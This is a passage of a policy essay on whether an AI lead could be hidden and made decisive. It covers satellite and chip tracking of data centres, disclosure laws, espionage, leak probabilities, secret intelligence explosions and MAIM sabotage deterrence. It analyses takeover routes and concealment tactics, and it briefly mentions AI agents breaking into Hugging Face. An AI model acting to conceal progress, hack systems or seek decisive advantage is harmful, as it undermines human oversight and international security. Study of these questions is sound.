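The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Images of a Google building in Omaha show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The institute used these to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a permit implies about 212. The institute then estimates the number of chips from a site's power and what it knows of the owner's purchases. American sites usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators and the owner's name.

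Epoch AI believes that four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some first attempts are much less accurate. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because its staff had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

The database started in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that the database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time. By 3 December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46 percent, although the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites.

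The database mostly omits data centres that opened before 2024 and misses many smaller ones, but much of what it leaves out is not secret. Other organisations keep their own lists. The Washington Times (2025) described a report by the intelligence company Strider and an American think tank that gave the addresses and computing capacity of 207 AI data centres in China. Governments also have their own satellites and can presumably do better than a research institute that buys its images. All of them have to keep looking, because the computing power of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

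Pictures can also expose false claims and unauthorised equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared a developer's announcements with images of its site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that it had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The paper also reports that xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35.

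The study found that satellite images are much better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones. A completed data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are doing. Epoch AI also concedes that even after a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it each user has. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms.

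A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to run its own AI researchers, so an observer trying to detect a hidden lead could look for a company with far more computing power than its customers seem to need. The observer would have to know how many customers the company serves and how much computing power each of them uses, and companies rarely publish the second figure.

Counting buildings is more useful for setting an upper limit on what a rival could be doing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site by that measure. Huawei could not use this site to overtake American companies through computing power alone. An unconfirmed report says the campus could grow to 50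 buildings.

### Chips and their suppliers

Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the memory they need, so analysts can estimate how many AI chips a country could have without finding its data centres. Epoch AI did this for Huawei, which depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could supply at home, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, partly because Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte of memory.

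If these estimates are right, a secret network of Huawei factories could not give China a large lead in computing power by 2028. But the estimates cover only chips that Huawei makes, and Chinese companies can also smuggle in foreign chips or rent them abroad. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*, the official who told Reuters about DeepSeek's chips also said the company had tried to get them through shell companies in South-East Asia.

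Rented chips are especially hard to track because the seller knows who bought them but not who rents them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies check who their customers are. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these checks, but Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe the proposal as effectively dead.

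Estimates of what a country can make have also been wrong. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said of an advanced chip that SMIC made despite American controls, "We got caught off guard". He told Newsio (2025) that the United States had seriously expanded its spying on AI and semiconductors only in the past two or three years. If he is right, the Americans were surprised partly because they had not been looking very hard, and may do better next time.

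Observers can also see a threat where none exists. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rival that cannot tell a real threat from a harmless project may attack a state that has nothing to hide.

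### Why better methods leave the fewest traces

A new method of training AI may take up only a few pages of text and code. Suppose two companies have identical data centres, and one finds a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing. The two sites would still look identical from space, draw the same power and contain the same chips. An observer who had measured a site's power use to within 40 percent could still be wrong by a factor of ten about what the company could do with that power.

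DeepSeek surprised American officials in roughly this way. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *AI's Sputnik Moment* (2025), the company claimed that R1 compared well with leading Western models and had cost far less to develop. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

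The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* credits two improvements in particular. The engineers programmed their chips in fine detail to work around slow connections between them. They also relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error without people guiding each step. Neither improvement required a new building or a large chip order that an analyst could have noticed.

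Most of what American intelligence knew beforehand is still classified. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. But senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations said the release had surprised them. The article infers that the agencies had done some initial research but had not warned policymakers about what DeepSeek had achieved or what it meant for the United States.

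It also lists signs that analysts could have seen. From 2023, Chinese media published admiring profiles of DeepSeek and described its ambition to build AI as capable as humans. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year in subsidies for computing. SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times. Most of this looks significant only in hindsight, because dozens of Chinese start-ups had large ambitions and help from a city government. SemiAnalysis's articles were a better warning, since they covered DeepSeek's actual capabilities.

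The best warning came from DeepSeek itself. It published technical papers on its models throughout 2024, and in November, two months before R1, it opened a preview of its reasoning model to the public. Americans could have noticed its progress then, but they failed to respond mainly because few people believed that a small Chinese company could have caught up. Even after R1 came out, Warner was asking whether it was as powerful as DeepSeek said, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). By then people could download the model and test it, although they couldn't check what it had cost.

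Katrina Mulligan, who handled OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, said in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior government officials before the company released its first reasoning model. The team told them OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and DeepSeek caught up five months later. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI had not expected that the first company to catch up would be Chinese.

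Observers therefore failed to anticipate DeepSeek even though it was publishing its work, and with R1 it caught up with the leaders but did not overtake them. If DeepSeek had kept the model to itself, its methods would have left almost nothing for outsiders to find. But the case does not show that computing power has stopped mattering. In *Import AI 398*, Clark called the reaction to DeepSeek somewhat overhyped because he expected American companies with many more chips to keep building very significant models. A new method also helps most when its owner has many chips to use it on, and outsiders can see those chips.

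Better training methods could also make the chips less visible by spreading them across several sites. Clark describes work by Google DeepMind on training one model in several distant data centres at once. The researchers cut the traffic between sites by a factor of about a hundred without losing much quality. They trained real models with up to four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but only simulated training for models of up to 100 billion. Leading models are far larger, so the results do not show that anyone could train one this way. If someone could, watching only the largest sites would become less reliable.

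The Soviet physicist Flyorov detected the American bomb project when relevant papers suddenly stopped appearing in scientific journals. This method would work poorly on the leading American AI companies, because they have published little about their advances for years. Hiring might be more informative. If a company stopped recruiting researchers while its results kept improving, it might have automated their work, but it might also have run short of money or started buying smaller companies for their staff.

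Outsiders can best judge a model's abilities by testing products that use it, but only after the company releases them. They could still infer that a hidden model exists if a company suddenly solved scientific problems, designed better chips or found software flaws much faster than its public models should allow. They would need to rule out an unusually good team of people as the cause, and they would see no such signs if the company kept its best results for its own research.

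### What companies have to report

Laws can require companies to disclose AI work that satellites can't detect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to tell the federal government about very large training runs, including planned ones, so it would have covered an unreleased model from the start. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a report on each new model when they release it. For models they use only internally, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. They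 must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who work on safety for warning the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

An official who read these summaries carefully might realise that a company had a much stronger model than it was selling. But the company writes the summaries, which must cover dangers such as mass casualties but need not compare the model with competitors' models. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so rivals and voters would not see them. The California law that requires the summaries does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows that law but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, takes effect in January 2027.

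The European Union's AI Act comes closer to revealing a model before its release. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to bring in outside evaluators in most cases. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines.

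These duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far they cover a model that never leaves the company. The threshold is based on the computing used in training, so it would identify a large model more reliably than an efficient one. Neither the European nor the American rules bind a Chinese company or ministry that sells nothing in those places.

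In June 2026 the White House issued an order that included pre-deployment partnerships with AI companies. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) hoped the order would mark a change of course, but said he would watch whether the administration used the partnerships to press companies to change their products for political reasons. A company that feared such pressure would have a reason to show the government less. Judging by their name, the partnerships also concern models that companies plan to deploy, and a company might never release its strongest research model.

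Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could see much more than these reports contain. But the promises are voluntary, and evaluators can warn outsiders only about what the companies show them and let them discuss.

### Spies and leakers

A spy inside a company could reveal what satellites and reports do not, such as how good an unreleased model is and how the company made it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing Google's AI secrets to benefit China. He had begun copying files in May 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, and the *New York Times* reported the breach more than a year later.

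Shah and Feldman warn that spies could also exploit shared data centres. More than 90 percent of the world's public data centres rent space to several companies, so an American company may be training a model beside a Chinese tenant's machines. They are worried about theft, but a spy who could steal a model would also learn how strong it was. This is one reason a foreign government might know a lot about a company's lead that is hidden from the public.

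Spying probably works better against American companies than against Chinese ones. AI Frontiers points out that American laboratories have had poor security, while China can watch its own citizens with few legal limits. Chinese companies release many models openly, but this reveals only what they choose to release. A government that catches a foreign agent in a laboratory also cannot tell whether the agent came to check the laboratory's progress or to steal its work.

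Information may also leak without spies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder spoke in detail about the company's computers and Huawei's chips. Analysts could compare his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data, which made the leak far more useful than a rumour.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how long a secret is likely to last. He wanted to show that large scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of giving it away in a year, deliberately or by accident. The chance of exposure by time t, in years, is

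1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks the secret in a given year. Grimes uses it as the yearly leak rate, and the exponential converts that rate into the chance of exposure within t years.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the American government's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, which he used. The FBI case gave the highest, about 245 in a million. The table applies the lowest and highest values to projects of different sizes.

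| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 3 | 71% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2% | 66% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02% | 1% |

If p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret, is at its lowest value, a secret project as large as the Manhattan Project would probably be exposed within three years, while 1,000 people could almost certainly keep a secret for five. At the highest value, the smaller group's secret would probably come out in that time too. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting whether an AI company could keep a secret until someone knows which value of p fits its staff.

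Three cases are far too few to settle that, and each figure depends on a guess about how many people knew. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, although he thought far fewer knew about the programme. He deliberately chose large numbers, which make conspirators look better at keeping secrets. If only 1,000 people knew about PRISM, p would be 30 times higher. The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret, since its doctors had published results in medical journals for decades.

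The choice of cases biases the result in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and a sample without successful secrets makes people look less discreet than they are. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his cautious assumptions more than make up for it. Nobody can check whether he is right, because secrets that were kept, like nuclear programmes that were never discovered, can't be counted.

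The formula also wrongly caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people know, because 1 − (1 − p)^N can never exceed 1. Using p × N as the rate instead would raise the first figure in the table from 71 to 80 percent, but would barely change the results for small groups.

It is also doubtful that p, each person's chance of leaking the secret, is constant. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's argument that people are more likely to reveal a secret when they have little to lose and much to gain. An AI researcher might lose a fortune in shares by talking, but might also believe that silence would endanger everyone. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) lets the number of people who know change over time but keeps the same low p.

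If each person who knew a secret had a 4 in a million chance of leaking it in a given year, a company where 5,000 employees knew it would expect one leak in about fifty years. Evidence from AI companies suggests a much higher rate. More than two dozen people talked to Mills about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, although they revealed only part of the secret.

Grimes considered only exposure by insiders, leaving out spies, satellites and outside investigators, all of which make a secret harder to keep. He also assumed that one leak is enough to end the secret, although a rival still has to believe the leaker. His formula fits the Manhattan Project badly, because most of its workers knew too little to count towards N, the number of people in on the secret, and those who leaked told the Soviet Union rather than the public.

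### If AI systems do most of the work

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing once AI does most AI research, think it would also be easier to keep secret. A few dozen people might direct thousands of AI workers. These workers would not resign, go home to their families or talk to a newspaper, and the company could monitor everything they wrote. In Grimes's formula, cutting the number of people who know from 5,000 to 50 lowers the chance of exposure within a year from 51 percent to about 1 percent, even with the highest p.

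Much of the usual physical evidence would also be missing. The company would have built most of its data centres before the intelligence explosion began, and a data centre running AI researchers looks the same from outside as one serving customers. The company would not have to reveal its lead to get money if it could sell weaker models or raise funds privately. People who make this argument think a secret intelligence explosion is plausible enough to worry about, though not necessarily likely.

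Sceptics reply that progress will probably be gradual, with competitors close behind, so no company could pull far ahead unnoticed. But if research speeds up and releases do not, outsiders may see a sudden jump where a company's staff saw gradual progress. Competition also gives less protection against a hidden lead if the leading companies all keep their best models internal.

Very few companies could attempt to hide an AI lead, so outsiders could concentrate on the one or two firms with enough chips. A government could also put inspectors inside those firms. This would work well if the US government wanted to inspect American companies, but much less well for a foreign government or the public.

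A company might also find it hard to keep the staff small. Companies tend to change slowly, and managers may not want to push colleagues out of the most important work. Those colleagues would notice that their jobs had changed, and people who left would still remember what they had seen, so many more people could know the secret than were working on it. Competitors and journalists would want to know why a successful company was suddenly keeping its researchers away from research.

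AI workers can also reveal a project, as OpenAI's agents did by breaking into Hugging Face. A company that replaced thousands of employees with AI agents would have fewer people who might talk, but many more agents whose actions outsiders might notice. The agents would also leave detailed logs of their work, which could be more useful to a spy than an interview with any employee.

Even a whistleblower might struggle to convince anyone. If a researcher announced that an intelligence explosion had begun, many people would take it for another exaggerated claim about AI. Pictures of huge data centres would not prove the claim, because companies are already building them. It would be much harder to dismiss if the researcher had logs of an AI system doing months of research unaided, or enough internal correspondence to show that the managers knew about it.

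## Whether a hidden AI lead could become decisive before rivals respond

A government or company that hides a lead in AI still has to make that lead decisive before its rivals respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case that a leader could do this. The title refers to AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely.

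Bostrom compared how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence with how far the second project is behind the first. If the transition takes weeks and the second project is six months behind, the first will finish before the second begins, and may then be able to stop the second from ever catching up. If the transition takes decades, several projects will go through it side by side. If it takes months, either could happen.

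Bostrom looked at earlier technology races to judge how far apart AI projects might be. The table lists the first two states in five of those races.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
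| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under a month |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The length of these gaps depends partly on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was a cruder design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a true equivalent until 1955. But if AI projects are usually months or years apart, a transition that took only weeks would probably leave one project with no close rival.

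None of these leads let one state dominate the world, although the United States was the only nuclear power for four years. In Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant suggested that the Americans could have won world domination by bombing Soviet cities immediately. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom's argument therefore requires superintelligence to give a much greater advantage than the first atomic bombs did.

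### Whether a slower transition could be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might get a decisive lead even if AI advanced gradually. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take three years at most and less than four months at the fastest. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would get that far ahead.

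A hidden AI project could pull ahead by using everyone else's published discoveries and keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with AI research, because people would still be doing them. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

Christiano objected that a project which kept everything to itself would fall behind competitors that sold their technology and spent the proceeds on more computers and research. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a parent company could fund a project for several years, as Google's parent company was then doing with DeepMind. Another reader suggested a better solution, selling access to the AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine.

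Other readers questioned the history. One thought the German army of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied it. The same reader noted that the Taliban fought the United States largely with 1980s weapons, yet the war ended in a political defeat for the Americans.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself, which was that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose every project makes ten discoveries a year and the leader is three years, or 30 discoveries, ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the others can make those 30 discoveries in about four months. The lead has shrunk as fast as progress has sped up, so it is no more decisive than before. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to keep 300 discoveries from its rivals.

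The correction applies when everyone speeds up together. A leader whose research speeds up alone extends its lead in both time and ideas. Secrecy could help, because rivals can't copy the leader's way of automating research if they don't know about it.

### What a secret speed-up would add to today's leads

The known leads in AI are months long. Competitors took about a year to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In October 2025 it estimated that the best models anyone can download were about three months behind the best overall. The downloadable models include American ones, such as Meta's, as well as Chinese ones.

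These estimates compare released models, so the real gap could be larger. If an American company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company released its own as soon as it was ready, a seven-month gap between the releases would mean a real gap of eleven months.

A simple example shows how much difference a secret speed-up could make. Suppose AI capability, measured perhaps by how long a task an AI can complete, doubles every four months. A company that is four months ahead then has twice its rival's capability. If the company automates its research in secret and works five times faster, it gets five doublings in the next four months, a factor of 32, while its rival gets one. Since it started at twice its rival's level, it is now 32 times ahead (2 × 32 ÷ 2). The rival would need 20 months at the old pace to reach the same level. In general,

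lead at the end = lead at the start + (speed-up − 1) × months of secrecy

The table starts from a four-month lead. It gives the new lead, measured in months at the rival's pace, with the ratio of the two capabilities in brackets.

| Speed of the leader's research | After 1 month | After 4 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rival's | 4 (2 times) | 4 (2 times) | 4 (2 times) |
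| Twice as fast | 5 (2.4 times) | 8 (4 times) | 12 (8 times) |
| Five times as fast | 8 (4 times) | 20 (32 times) | 36 (512 times) |
| Ten times as fast | 13 (9.5 times) | 40 (about 1,000 times) | 76 (about 500,000 times) |

The highest figures are hard to take seriously, because nobody knows whether capability could keep doubling that many times. A speed-up of five or ten is also an assumption. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe how a much larger speed-up might come about. They imagine a company running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. But the copies would have to share the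 company's chips for their experiments, and might spend much of their time waiting.

Theft could also end the lead suddenly. If a spy copied the model after four months, the rival would still need enough chips to run it on a similar scale.

### Why a better model is not yet power

An AI that can complete tasks 32 times as long does not make its owner 32 times as powerful, because to defeat another great power, a state would still have to design new weapons, build factories to make them, test them and train people to use them. Rivals could see much of this far more easily than the AI research.

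A project would also start out small. In the discussion run by Grace, Christiano pointed out that a team with a $1 billion budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still produce only $10 trillion, a modest part of the roughly $80 trillion the world was producing each year. He could more easily imagine a company taking over if the world suddenly realised how valuable the company's assets were. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if AI research became what mattered most. But he thought this would have to take other people by surprise, and a hidden lead would make that more likely.

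Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to a decisive AI lead. Even a state with a huge lead could not safely attack a rival that could destroy its cities. Hendrycks and colleagues list inventions that might remove this danger, including sensors that find submarines, systems that locate mobile missile launchers, and a defence that shoots down every missile.

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains why strong states usually want to prove their strength, doubts that an AI lead would enable a successful first strike against a nuclear rival. He argues that the attacker could never rehearse against the real target, and that the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. His paper appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that the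 University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and RAND commissioned. Two guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez similarly argued that even a 95 percent effective first strike would not be good enough, because it would leave 30 of 600 warheads.

Others think AI could eventually make such a strike possible, but not quickly. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need another two to five years. Defenders could build more weapons, keep them on higher alert or find allies, though Pimpale expects the attacker's AI to adapt faster than they can. Keeping the lead secret for four months would be of little use in a project that takes years.

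### Ways to use a lead that need little hardware

An AI leader might not need factories. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon requires a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a possible "wonder weapon" that gets past an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems. Rodriguez's guests thought a cyberattack was the most likely way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Even people in command bunkers 700 metres underground need a network to send orders to missile crews.

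A cyberattack on nuclear command would have to work completely the first time, and the attacker could not test it on the real network. A failed attempt might start a war while the rival could still launch its nuclear weapons. The AI leader would risk much less by attacking its rivals' AI projects, because it would still be ahead if the attack failed or only partly worked. The leader could quietly sabotage their training runs to extend its lead while it worked on something more decisive.

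Persuasion would need even less equipment. An AI that was very good at influencing people might help its owner win over officials and voters, at home or abroad. But those people could often notice the attempt, and public opinion usually changes slowly.

How a state uses a hidden lead matters at least as much as the size of the lead. Suppose a state hides eight months of fast research and then needs two years to build new weapons, leaving it vulnerable for 32 months. A rival that notices the construction in month 12, takes six months to believe it and decide what to do, and spends two more preparing sabotage will act in month 20, a year before the weapons are ready. If the state needs only three months after the research to prepare a cyber operation, it will be ready in month 11, before the rival has noticed anything. So a hidden lead of a few months is dangerous mainly if software alone can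 make it decisive, which nobody has shown.

### The threat to sabotage whoever leads

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack long before a leader is ready. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would expect them to disable its project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in this situation.

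Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and that China might attack.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. China therefore sabotages American AI development and delays it by at least six months.
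3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

He gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent, and each of the others about 60 percent if the claims before it are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described.

China might notice a hidden American lead in AI and respond before it became decisive. China has capable spies, and American AI companies are not secure enough to keep them out. An intelligence explosion would probably take months or years, which would give China time to notice. China would also have reason to respond, because it would be in danger if the Americans lost control of their AI. On the other hand, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they could receive accurate reports about an American project and still fail to see why it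 mattered.

The second claim depends partly on how easily China could sabotage the leader's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps, from spying and secret tampering with a model, through open cyberattacks on power and cooling, to missile strikes on data centres. A leader could bury its data centres, but they think this would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and cost several hundred billion dollars. China might still hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to steal the model and catch up. Progress is also gradual, so there would be no obvious day to attack.

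Delaney supports the third claim by arguing that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. American leaders might also find it easier to slow down if they could cite their own safety concerns. But they might think China was bluffing, or carry on in protected data centres. China could reduce the risk of retaliation by agreeing to limit its own AI as well.

His percentages are personal judgements, and the claims influence one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

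### How the threat encourages hiding

A state that fears sabotage has a reason to conceal its progress. Delaney notes that if the United States expected China to attack and itself to back down, it might do best not to race "visibly". Even if both governments agreed to slow down, either could try to build superintelligence in secret unless the other could reliably check on it.

In a critique in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold writes that a state in this position might also spread false information to make itself look less advanced, and could even use AI to design the campaign. He thinks this would be rational, but that it would make the arrangement less stable if the other side found out.

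MAIM therefore relies on rivals being able to spy on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that they can, and write that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Delaney points out that someone who wanted MAIM to work might advise companies not to adopt the highest level of security, so that foreign governments could see what they were doing. But the same weakness would help those governments steal the models.

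Arnold finds four problems with the idea that governments could watch each other closely enough:

- **They may measure the wrong things.** Counting chips and data centres reveals little about better methods.
- **AI may advance too fast.** A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts had understood what had happened.
- **The work is spread out.** At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some of them at several sites, and more are doing so in allied countries.
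- **Spying can itself cause a crisis.** The other side can easily mistake it for theft.

Arnold worries most about these problems combining. Each government knows that it might miss a breakthrough by its rival, and that the rival has the same fear. If it expects the rival to attack on weak evidence, it has a reason to attack first.

### Whether sabotage could stop a hidden project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that MAIM would work even with better information. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a rival would attack. A state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see when it has crossed, and both must know where the line is.

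Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI thinks this is far too late, because a state that reached it might gain a decisive lead before anyone could respond. It is also hard to tell when a state has crossed the line. AI already does part of the work at AI companies, and its share can grow a little with each new model. A foreign government would have to judge from outside what a model can do, which even its developers often can't predict.

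Hendrycks and colleagues say states could get better information by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI also finds this plan circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI.

It is also unclear whether sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice the damage and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither stopped the other. The analyst acknowledges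 that this is a small sample.

A delay could still matter a great deal. If a leader is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight, it loses the lead. But the rival would need to know roughly how large the lead was, and if the leader had hidden most of it, the rival might do too little to erase it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to Arnold and several other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without any agreed system, frightened governments would attack on even worse information. They think that in most forecasts, rivals would have months or years between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines.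 No one has brought down the American power grid, even though American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and other researchers at RAND, is that threatening to destroy a state's AI project gives it little reason to stop, because it would lose the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. They add that if it did so and refused inspections, its rivals would learn how dangerous it was.

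That answer works better against an open race than a hidden one. Rivals would notice a state digging huge shelters for its computers, but not one automating research in data centres it already uses for customers. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create this problem. But their argument still depends on rivals seeing the danger in time, and the threat of sabotage gives each state a stronger reason to hide its progress.

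However, secrecy might not protect the leader from small attacks. Cyberattacks are already common between rival states, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that military hackers need little excuse to prepare them. A government might therefore interfere with a foreign project merely because it suspects a lead. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, attackers with less to lose would also hit more projects that posed no threat.

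MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, where rivals could see a violation more easily than in a laboratory's methods. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them.

### Whether faster or more open development would steady rivals

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before advanced AI arrives. In a paper with colleagues, she argues that governments in this period can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend, so they assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AI developed quickly and rivals could observe its progress, this period would be shorter and governments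 would have less reason to attack out of fear. AI could later help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret their actions.

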